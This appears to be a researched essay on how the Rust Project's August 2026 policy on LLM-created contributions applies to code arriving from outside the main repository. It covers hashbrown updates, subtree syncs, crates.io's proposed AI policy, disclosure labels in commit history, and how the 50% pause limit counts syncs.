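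On 11 April, *Update hashbrown to 0.17* (clarfonthey, 2026) proposed moving the standard library to the new version, mainly to get the two fixes. The old version requirement didn't allow 0.17.0, so the update had to change both the requirement and the lock file. A bot warned that the PR modified the lock file, which people sometimes do by accident when they switch branches. It then assigned Mark-Simulacrum as reviewer from eight candidates. clarfonthey notified Ralf Jung, who had noticed the potential undefined behaviour while using one of Miri's stricter checks.

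Mark-Simulacrum ran a speed test, which showed a small improvement, and approved the update the same day. The full tests took a little over three hours, and the PR merged on 12 April, six days after hashbrown's release. A comparison afterwards showed no changes in test results. Rust's bot assigned the update to Rust 1.97.0, scheduled for July. Nobody in the PR asked whether an LLM had written any of the new hashbrown code. The August policy, which came months later, wouldn't have required anyone to ask.

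The compiler has a separate lock file, so it needed its own update, which cuviper (2026), in *compiler*, proposed on 13 April. During the review, Mark-Simulacrum pointed out that other packages were still bringing in older versions of hashbrown. For example, the object package, which reads compiled files, was using 0.15.5. Cargo can include incompatible versions of a package side by side, so updating one copy doesn't remove the others. Similarly, if hashbrown's maintainers adopted an AI rule, the compiler could keep using earlier versions for years.

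### Who maintains hashbrown and whether it has an AI rule

hashbrown's repository belongs to the rust-lang organisation, according to docs.rs' *hashbrown 0.17.1*, and the package has a special option for building it into the standard library. The August policy therefore excludes it twice, as another rust-lang repository and as a crates.io dependency. The maintainers also make changes specifically for Rust. The only addition listed for version 0.17.1, released on 20 April, is a function called rustc_try_insert, which cuviper contributed. Its name suggests that it is for Rust's own use.

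hashbrown has no known AI rule, although at least one contributor has used AI on a change to it. In February 2026, morrisonlevi told Amanieu, who was reviewing the change, that AI had helped to resolve conflicts and apply review feedback. A commit also listed the AI code editor Cursor as a co-author. morrisonlevi had gone over the code and thought it looked good, but did "not yet know hashbrown well". It is unclear whether the change was merged.

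No known rule required this disclosure, but it helped the reviewer by explaining what the AI had done and how far to rely on the author's own check. Part of the change dealt with finding a free slot for a new entry. LLM-created code like this would probably fail the "non-critical" condition if someone proposed it in the main repository now, because a mistake in how a table manages its memory can cause undefined behaviour. hashbrown's maintainers can accept such code if they are satisfied with it.

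### Packages that Rust teams own

The Rust Project's *Rust crate ownership policy* requires every package in the organisation to have at least one Rust team as an owner. The policy covers official packages, which a team maintains for other programmers to use (its example is libc), and packages that exist mainly for the Project's own tools. People outside the owning team can be allowed to merge changes but not to publish new versions. The team therefore has some control over what reaches the registry, even if a bot publishes it.

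If one of these packages has a security problem that affects a program Rust distributes, the Project has to handle it as a bug in that program. So Rust's teams already accept responsibility for this code's effects, although the August policy doesn't apply to how people write it.

The compiler team has further rules for the packages it maintains. Everyone who can approve changes to the main repository should also be able to approve changes to these packages, and major changes should have several reviewers. Otherwise, the Rust Project lets each package's maintainers choose their own practices. A compiler reviewer could therefore reject an LLM-created change in the main repository because it affects soundness, then approve similar code in one of the team's packages without breaking the August policy.

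The compiler team may also move part of the compiler into its own package, after discussing the move and agreeing to add the package to the team's list. The August policy would then no longer cover that code, just as it would no longer cover rustdoc if the rustdoc team moved it to a subtree. People would have ordinary reasons for such a move, such as making the code available to other projects.

However, the same document has a rule that applies on both sides of this boundary. If a change in one of these packages would alter the Rust language, its authors should involve the lang team. The compiler team could add a similar requirement for LLM-created code that affects soundness, at least in the packages it maintains. That would be much easier than setting a project-wide policy, because the compiler team already sets the rules for those packages.

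### Packages that outsiders own

Rust's teams have no such power over packages that belong to other people. The standard library uses several of these, some only on particular systems. For example, it needs hermit-abi to run on Hermit, a small operating system, and fortanix-sgx-abi to run on Fortanix's platform for Intel SGX. The maintainers of these packages can adopt any AI rule, or none, and change it without telling anyone at Rust.

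A package can also pass from the Project to outsiders. The random number package rand may once have belonged to the Project, which now lists it as "expatriated". The standard library still uses rand, but only for tests and speed measurements. A mistake in rand could make a test less reliable, but it isn't part of the standard library that programmers install.

If the maintainers of an outside package began accepting LLM-created code that Rust's developers didn't trust, Rust could keep the version in its lock file, switch to another package or write its own replacement. Keeping the old version would mean missing later fixes, as it would with LLVM. A replacement in the main repository would be a lot of work and would have to follow the August policy. A compiler team member who also maintained the package could argue for a different rule there, but would have no special authority over the other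 maintainers.

### What the crates.io team controls

A policy on AI from "crates.io" sounds as if it would apply to every package on the registry. The crates.io team did propose an AI policy in May 2026, but only for the software that runs the registry. Different people make the rules for the software, the service and the packages:

| What the rule covers | Who sets it | Subject of the rule |
|---|---|---|
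| The registry's own software | The crates.io team | How people contribute code to the website and its servers, including the proposed AI policy |
| Publishing on the registry | The Rust Project, with the crates.io team enforcing it | What people may publish, including limits on spam and on claiming names they don't use |
| The code in a package | The package's maintainers | What contributions they accept, including any AI rule |

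The rules for publishing date from 7 November 2023. Rust Blog's *crates.io Policy Update RFC* (2023) describes them mainly as a response to spam and name squatting (registering package names only to keep others from having them). The team may delete packages that break the rules, usually after giving the author a chance to explain, according to the Rust Project's *crates.io policy update*. There is no known requirement for authors to disclose LLM use.

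In the forum thread *Should we have an AI Filter?*, people discussed labels for AI-written packages. One objection was that publishers would label their own packages and could lie. Another participant, speaking as someone involved in Rust's language design, couldn't imagine adding such a label to the language.

The team can still make packages easier to inspect. In July, Rust Blog's *crates.io development update* (2026) announced a viewer that shows the exact files Cargo downloads, which can differ from those in a package's repository. The team was also building a tool to compare two published versions. That would help reviewers of PRs like the hashbrown update, where the main repository shows a new version and checksum but none of the changed package code.

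The registry's own software also affects security, although a rule for that software doesn't cover packages. If a bug made the registry send the wrong file, Cargo would detect that its checksum didn't match the one in Rust's lock file. But a bug in the registry's login system might let an attacker publish a new version under a maintainer's name, and that version's checksum would be correct. The crates.io team is changing how accounts work, in what it says are "small, carefully reviewed steps".

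### The proposal to adopt CPython's policy

On 21 May 2026, Turbo87 (2026) proposed a policy for the registry's software in *Add AI tools policy*. The text came almost word for word from CPython, the main implementation of Python. Turbo87 removed one sentence about Python's testing principles because crates.io has no equivalent document.

Turbo87 thought CPython's policy matched how the team already worked and was a reasonable starting point. At the time, neither of the two RFCs for a project-wide policy was close to consensus, and the proposed policy for the main repository didn't cover the registry. If Rust later adopted a project-wide policy, the crates.io team could align with it.

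The Python Developer's Guide's *Guidelines for using AI tools* make people responsible for whatever they submit, with or without AI. They must review AI output in detail and be able to explain their changes in their own words. They don't have to find a reviewer first, and no part of the code is off limits. The guidelines also forbid changing or bypassing tests just to make them pass.

CPython's guidelines differ most from the August policy in how they treat prose. They allow AI help with writing comments, especially for people writing in a language that isn't their own, and let AI supplement a contributor's knowledge when writing documentation. The August policy bans LLM-created comments and documentation, with exceptions for translation and trivial changes. It's unclear whether CPython's "comments" means comments in code, messages to maintainers or both.

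CPython's maintainers may close unproductive PRs and block people who keep opening them, whether or not they use AI. clarfonthey found "productive" too vague and suggested giving examples of what the crates.io team didn't want, such as large numbers of cosmetic fixes, poorly justified changes and careless submissions. The general wording lets maintainers reject bad work without proving where it came from, but examples would help newcomers know what to expect.

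clarfonthey also asked whether the team ran any other public repositories. If so, it might make more sense to present the text as the team's policy rather than as one repository's. Python's version applies to contributions throughout its GitHub organisation, but Turbo87's proposal would put the text in the repository for the registry's software.

### Whether contributors should have to disclose AI use

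CPython's guidelines say disclosure is "appreciated, while not required", though contributors should be prepared to explain how they used a tool. The August policy for Rust's main repository requires contributors to disclose LLM-created code.

In a comment on the crates.io proposal, clarfonthey favoured asking everyone to disclose AI use, with no punishment for forgetting. Even projects that welcome AI often want to know when people use it. The terminal program Ghostty, for example, welcomes AI but asks contributors to disclose it. clarfonthey acknowledged that crates.io probably received few enough PRs for its maintainers to ask each author individually.

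LawnGnome wanted the team to require disclosure of LLM use, for legal reasons and to help with review. If LLM-generated code later turned out to have copyright problems, the team would need to know which changes to examine. A reviewer who knows that an LLM wrote a database query in a PR, for instance, can ask whether the author understands it before spending an hour on the details.

The Rust Foundation, which supports the Project, has had an *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026) in force since 4 May. It requires the Foundation's employees and contractors to disclose significant AI involvement in their work where appropriate, but doesn't apply to other contributors to the Project. If crates.io kept disclosure voluntary, a Foundation employee might therefore have to disclose AI use in a PR that a volunteer could submit without disclosing it.

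The worry behind RFC 3950, that compulsory disclosure erodes trust, would apply to crates.io too. clarfonthey's idea of not formally punishing people who forget to disclose wouldn't stop hostile comments from people who object to any use of LLMs. The team would have to moderate those separately.

The proposal was still open on 22 May, and the crates.io team's July update doesn't mention it. It is unclear whether the team has since adopted it, or whether any final version requires disclosure.

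## What happens to disclosure, review and limits when outside code arrives

The August 2026 policy requires authors to disclose LLM-created code, requires both author and reviewer to understand it, and stops merges of it if it makes up too large a share. These rules apply to PRs in the main repository. Outside code also arrives in a PR, but the person who opens that PR has usually only run a sync, moved a link or changed a version number. Other people wrote and reviewed the code earlier, under other rules.

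### What the ai-assisted label records

The Rust Project advises a reviewer who takes on an LLM-created PR to add the "ai-assisted" label first. The label covers the whole PR and shows that an LLM created at least part of the change, but not which part or how much. The author has to explain that in the disclosure.

LLM-created PRs also go to the private Zulip channel for the experiment. Under the Rust Project's policy, members may use the channel to discuss whether a PR meets the conditions, but not its technical design or the author's effort and intentions. The channel is for collecting information, and members aren't supposed to use it as another hurdle for the PR.

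A sync would normally arrive without the label, because the disclosure question is about the person who opens the PR. The Rust Project's template has a box that reads "I did not use an LLM to create a change in this PR." A Clippy maintainer who copies 80 commits with a script can truthfully tick it, even if LLMs created most of those commits. The maintainer could still mention the LLM-created commits in the description, but no known rule requires it.

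The Rust Project's instructions for agents let an agent change which commit a submodule points to if the user explicitly asks. The author would then have to disclose that an LLM changed the commit identifier, but not that LLMs had written any of the new code it brings in.

Anyone who wants to know how outside code came about therefore has to look for whatever record its own developers kept:

| Route | What enters the main repository's history | Where an earlier disclosure might be |
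|---|---|---|
| Subtree | The subproject's commits | In the commit messages, or in the original PR in the subproject's repository |
| Submodule | A new commit identifier | In the linked repository's commits and PRs |
| crates.io dependency | A new version number and checksum | In the package's own repository, if it is public |

LLVM's "Assisted-by:" lines, for example, stay in LLVM's history. A search of the main repository's history would not find them.

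### The argument over recording LLM use in the history

On 9 June 2026, while the policy was still a draft, Walter Pearce commented on jyn514's PR to object to the label. Labels exist only on GitHub, so someone who downloads the repository gets every commit but no labels. To find LLM-created code, they would have to ask GitHub for the labelled PRs and match each one to its commits. Pearce suggested adding a line to the commit message instead, such as the "Co-Authored-By" line that some coding tools add. That line stays with the code and generally includes the model's name.

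Nelson proposed a compromise. A bot could copy the label into the PR's description, and bors, the bot that merges Rust's PRs, would then include it in the merge commit. But Nelson worried that in a few years outsiders would search the history for people to harass. Moderators can lock the discussion on a PR, but Nelson didn't think GitHub let them do the same for comments on commits. Nobody could remove the label from the merge commit, either, without rewriting the main branch's history.

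When Nelson asked what the record was for, Pearce said an experiment should let people learn which code LLMs had changed, which models people were using, and where each model did well or struggled. With only a label, somebody would have to contact each author to find out. Pearce worried more that Rust might one day need to remove everything a particular model had written, perhaps because the US government had banned the model or somebody had maliciously manipulated it.

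Nelson did not think it was realistic to remove one model's work as if it had never existed. Programmers build later changes on earlier ones, so this would usually mean a full rewrite. Nelson compared it to changing the project's licence against one contributor's wishes and trying to remove that person's code.

Nelson is probably right about removal, but a record would also help people find code they want to recheck. If a model turned out to make a particular kind of mistake, reviewers could look for it first in the code that model wrote. LawnGnome wanted disclosure at crates.io for a similar reason, in case LLM-generated code later had copyright problems.

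Other people in the thread objected to the "Co-Authored-By" line itself. One pointed out that an LLM is not legally an author in many countries, and thought the line read like an advertisement. Another said that most such lines come from Claude Code and Copilot, while tools such as Codex don't add them unless told to, so an audit would "miss half of the picture". Some tools also credit themselves when they are using another company's model. This makes the line poor evidence of which model wrote the code, one of the main things Pearce wanted to know.

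A project member then suggested leaving individual commits alone and putting a note in the merge message. Pearce accepted this as a compromise, as long as a program could read the note. Another member thought it was useful to know which model was used, but critical to record whether a merge contained any LLM-assisted code.

### What the project adopted

The Rust Project's PR template had no question about LLMs in June. At least two versions with such a question appeared after the policy came out, and it is unclear which is newer.

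One version of the Rust Project's template includes a warning that the PR description will become part of the merge commit's message, with instructions for marking any part, "such as your LLM disclosure", that the author wants to keep out of the permanent history. In the 20 August version, the two checkboxes are in a section that bors leaves out of the merge commit, but an explanation that the author writes below that section does go into the history.

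Neither version calls for disclosing which model was used. The Rust Project's guide for authors, *Writing code with LLMs*, gives a "Co-Authored-By" line with a model's name as an example of a bad disclosure, and the instructions for agents forbid adding such lines to commits.

The outcome is closer to what Nelson wanted. Searching the history finds only the disclosures that authors left in, so a merge commit without one doesn't show that the author worked without an LLM. But authors who fear harassment can be honest with their reviewers without leaving a permanent public record. It is not known whether anyone built the bot that would have copied the label.

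Even under Pearce's original proposal, nobody could have compiled a full list of the LLM-created code in a Rust release. They might have found some of the subtree code if the subprojects' commit messages had the same kind of line. For LLVM or hashbrown, they would still have had to search that project's own repository.

### What a reviewer can check in a sync

The policy's review condition depends on two people being able to read and fully understand the change. According to the guide for authors, contributors should therefore start with one PR at a time, keep each change small enough to understand fully, and reread all of it before opening the PR.

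Syncs can be far too large for this. The Clippy sync mentioned earlier added or removed 7,283 lines in 235 files. At ten seconds a line, a reviewer would need about 20 hours to read them. The maintainer who opened the PR would have to read them too, because the condition also applies to authors. Clippy syncs every two weeks, so they would soon have another sync to read.

The policy avoids the problem by excluding subtrees. The reviewer of a sync mostly has to check the copying: whether the maintainer resolved any conflicts correctly, whether the PR contains files that don't belong in it, and whether everything still builds and passes its tests. For a version update, the reviewer can also measure the effect on speed, as Mark-Simulacrum did before approving the new hashbrown. Nobody in that PR discussed reading the package's code again.

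Resolving a conflict can produce code that no earlier reviewer has seen, so it deserves a closer look than the rest. Maintainers usually resolve conflicts in the outbound sync, where the subproject's own reviewers can check the result. If they resolve one in the inbound sync with an LLM's help, the person who opens the PR should tick the second box, because they have used an LLM to create a change in it. The policy doesn't make clear whether its five conditions would then apply to those few lines.

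The Rust Project also advises reviewers not to merge a PR unless they are confident in that part of the code. With a sync, this confidence has to come mainly from trust in the people who first reviewed the code.

### The checks that remain

Upstream review is the most important of the remaining checks. The 80 commits in a sync may have gone through dozens of small PRs, each reviewed by somebody who knew the tool and had time to read the changes. That is likely to find more mistakes than a single reviewer reading everything at once, so it makes sense not to demand a second full review. But the main repository sets no minimum standard for upstream review. Clippy applies the same policy in its own repository, so LLM-created code from there should already have met the five conditions. Miri requires a mentor, and rust-analyzer requires only that the contributor understand the work. For a subtree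 with no known AI rule, the main repository's reviewer has to rely on the maintainers' ordinary habits.

The main repository's automatic tests apply to every approved PR, whoever wrote the code. The Rust Project's page for bors describes a merge queue with an automatic build. If the build fails, bors doesn't merge the PR, though a reviewer can clear the failure and have bors retry. Reviewers can also request a trial build on selected systems before they approve a PR.

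The merge queue tests a subproject's changes with the current compiler code just before merging them. This matters because the subproject may have tested those changes with an older compiler. Homu, an older merge bot whose name remains in hidden markers in Rust's PR template, worked on the same principle that tests should run just before a merge and not only when a PR arrives.

However, tests find only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. Rust included a version of hashbrown with two known bugs until April, so those bugs evidently got through the main repository's tests. I found no sign that an LLM wrote either bug, but a similar mistake by an LLM could get through too. The policy warns that soundness is hard to test. It also holds LLM-created PRs to a higher testing standard than other PRs, but that standard doesn't apply to outside code.

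After the merge, users of nightly releases can still find problems before the code reaches most programmers. The hashbrown update was due to reach them about three months after it was merged.

### How the 50% limit works

If more than half of the PRs merged in a six-week window are LLM-created, reviewers may not merge any more LLM-created PRs until the share falls below 50%. The pause lasts at least ten days. The Rust Project chose six weeks to match Rust's release cycle and ten days to match its usual final comment period. The ten-day minimum also stops the rule from switching on and off every few days.

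The aim is to prevent LLMs from "overwhelming" the codebase or becoming something contributors need in practice. During a pause, the teams are supposed to discuss how the experiment is going, whether the policy should change, and whether there is still room for contributors who choose not to use LLMs.

The limit counts PRs, not lines or commits, so a typo fix has the same weight as a sync of several thousand lines. Take an invented example in which reviewers merge 600 PRs in six weeks, 60 of them with the "ai-assisted" label. One of the other 540 is a sync with 80 commits from a subproject, and LLMs created 50 of those commits. The policy does not say how to count this sync. Here are four ways to do it:

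| Treatment of the sync | LLM-created PRs | All merged PRs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PR that is not LLM-created | 60 | 600 | 10.0% |
| One LLM-created PR | 61 | 600 | 10.2% |
| Left out completely | 60 | 599 | 10.0% |
| Each commit counted as if it were a PR | 110 | 679 | 16.2% |

As long as the limit counts PRs, the sync can add at most one to the number of LLM-created PRs. That would matter only if the share were already almost exactly half. For example, 300 labelled PRs out of 600 would not pause merges, because the rule requires more than half. Labelling the sync too would raise the count to 301 and pause them.

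The last row departs from the policy, which never mentions commits, but it shows how much the choice of unit matters. Even by that count, the share in this example stays far below the 50% limit. Passing it would take 23 such syncs in six weeks, and Clippy is scheduled for about three.

Counting PRs works better for protecting contributors and reviewers than for limiting how much of the codebase LLMs write. Many LLM-created PRs could crowd out people who prefer to write their own code, and would take up reviewers' time in the main repository. A sync does neither, because its contributors have already worked with reviewers elsewhere. But the number of PRs is a poor measure of how much of the main repository's own code LLMs have written, and it leaves out nearly all the code that comes from outside.

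A subproject can have its own limit. In the example, 62.5% of the commits in the sync were LLM-created. If the subproject were Clippy, each commit were a separate PR, and the share stayed the same for six weeks, Clippy's version of the rule would stop further LLM-created merges into Clippy. LLVM, Miri and rust-analyzer have no equivalent limit in their written rules.

### Whether a pause would stop a sync

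Whether a sync counts as an LLM-created PR also affects what happens to it during a pause. If it does, it would have to wait at least ten days, along with any bug fixes in it. Meanwhile the two copies of the subproject would drift further apart, making the next sync harder. If it doesn't, it can go in as usual, and LLM-created code will keep arriving from outside while the main repository is closed to LLM-created PRs from its own contributors.

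The second reading fits the policy better, because the policy doesn't cover outside code. It also avoids punishing a subproject's maintainers for what contributors to the main repository have done. Still, someone whose own careful PR is waiting might struggle to see why a much larger batch of LLM-created code can go ahead.

The Rust Project strongly suggests automating the limit, so that nobody can accuse reviewers of enforcing it inconsistently. It is not known whether anyone has automated it. A program that only counted labels would treat an unlabelled sync as an ordinary PR (the first row of the table), even if nobody had decided that syncs should be counted that way.

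A program could also recognise syncs and leave them out. One of Rust's bots already makes a similar exception in compiler-builtins, where it warns contributors if their PR contains merge commits. Syncs can legitimately contain such commits, so the bot skips PRs created by the project's automation, which it recognises by their titles. *Update the `no-merges` PR title* (Beránek, 2025) updated the bot's settings after the title of the automatic PRs changed. If nobody makes such corrections, a counter that relies on titles could start counting syncs again without anyone noticing.

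### What is known since August 2026

There are no known published figures on how many PRs have the "ai-assisted" label. There are also no known reports of maintainers disputing a sync because it contained LLM-created code, or of anyone tracing a defect in Rust to LLM-created code from outside the project.

Judging by their titles, Rust's official posts are not about the LLM experiment. On 2 September, the community newsletter This Week in Rust (2026) listed a report on program management in July and August. It listed the infrastructure team's quarterly recap on 14 October and the results of Google Summer of Code on 11 November. The first two posts cover enough of the project's work that they could still mention the experiment.

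On 21 October, This Week in Rust also listed Rust 1.99.1, a small follow-up to 1.99. Such releases usually fix mistakes in the previous version, and Rust published them long before anyone used an LLM to write code for it. Such a release is evidence about LLMs only if someone traces the mistake to a particular change and finds out how its author wrote it.

The official forum thread, *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, had no figures either by 23 October. A participant there promised a survey of maintainers and recent contributors, with more detailed questions than whether they accept or reject LLMs altogether. No results are known. The survey may help the teams revise the policy, but it will measure opinions of LLM-created code, not how often that code is wrong.

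Some of the missing figures would be easy to get. The label is public, so anyone can count the merged PRs that have it and compare that number with the total. It would be harder to tell whether the policy had changed anything, because there is little from before August to compare the count with. The count would also leave out PRs whose authors hid their LLM use.

The experiment will provide little information about outside code even if the teams publish everything they collect. Nelson wants to know whether contributors to the main repository are doing interesting and useful things with LLMs, whether they are learning and whether they come back. To find out whether the exclusion makes Rust less safe, somebody would have to compare how often LLM-created changes to an upstream project cause bugs with how often other changes to the same project do. LLVM's "Assisted-by:" lines might be a starting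 point, though an incomplete one.
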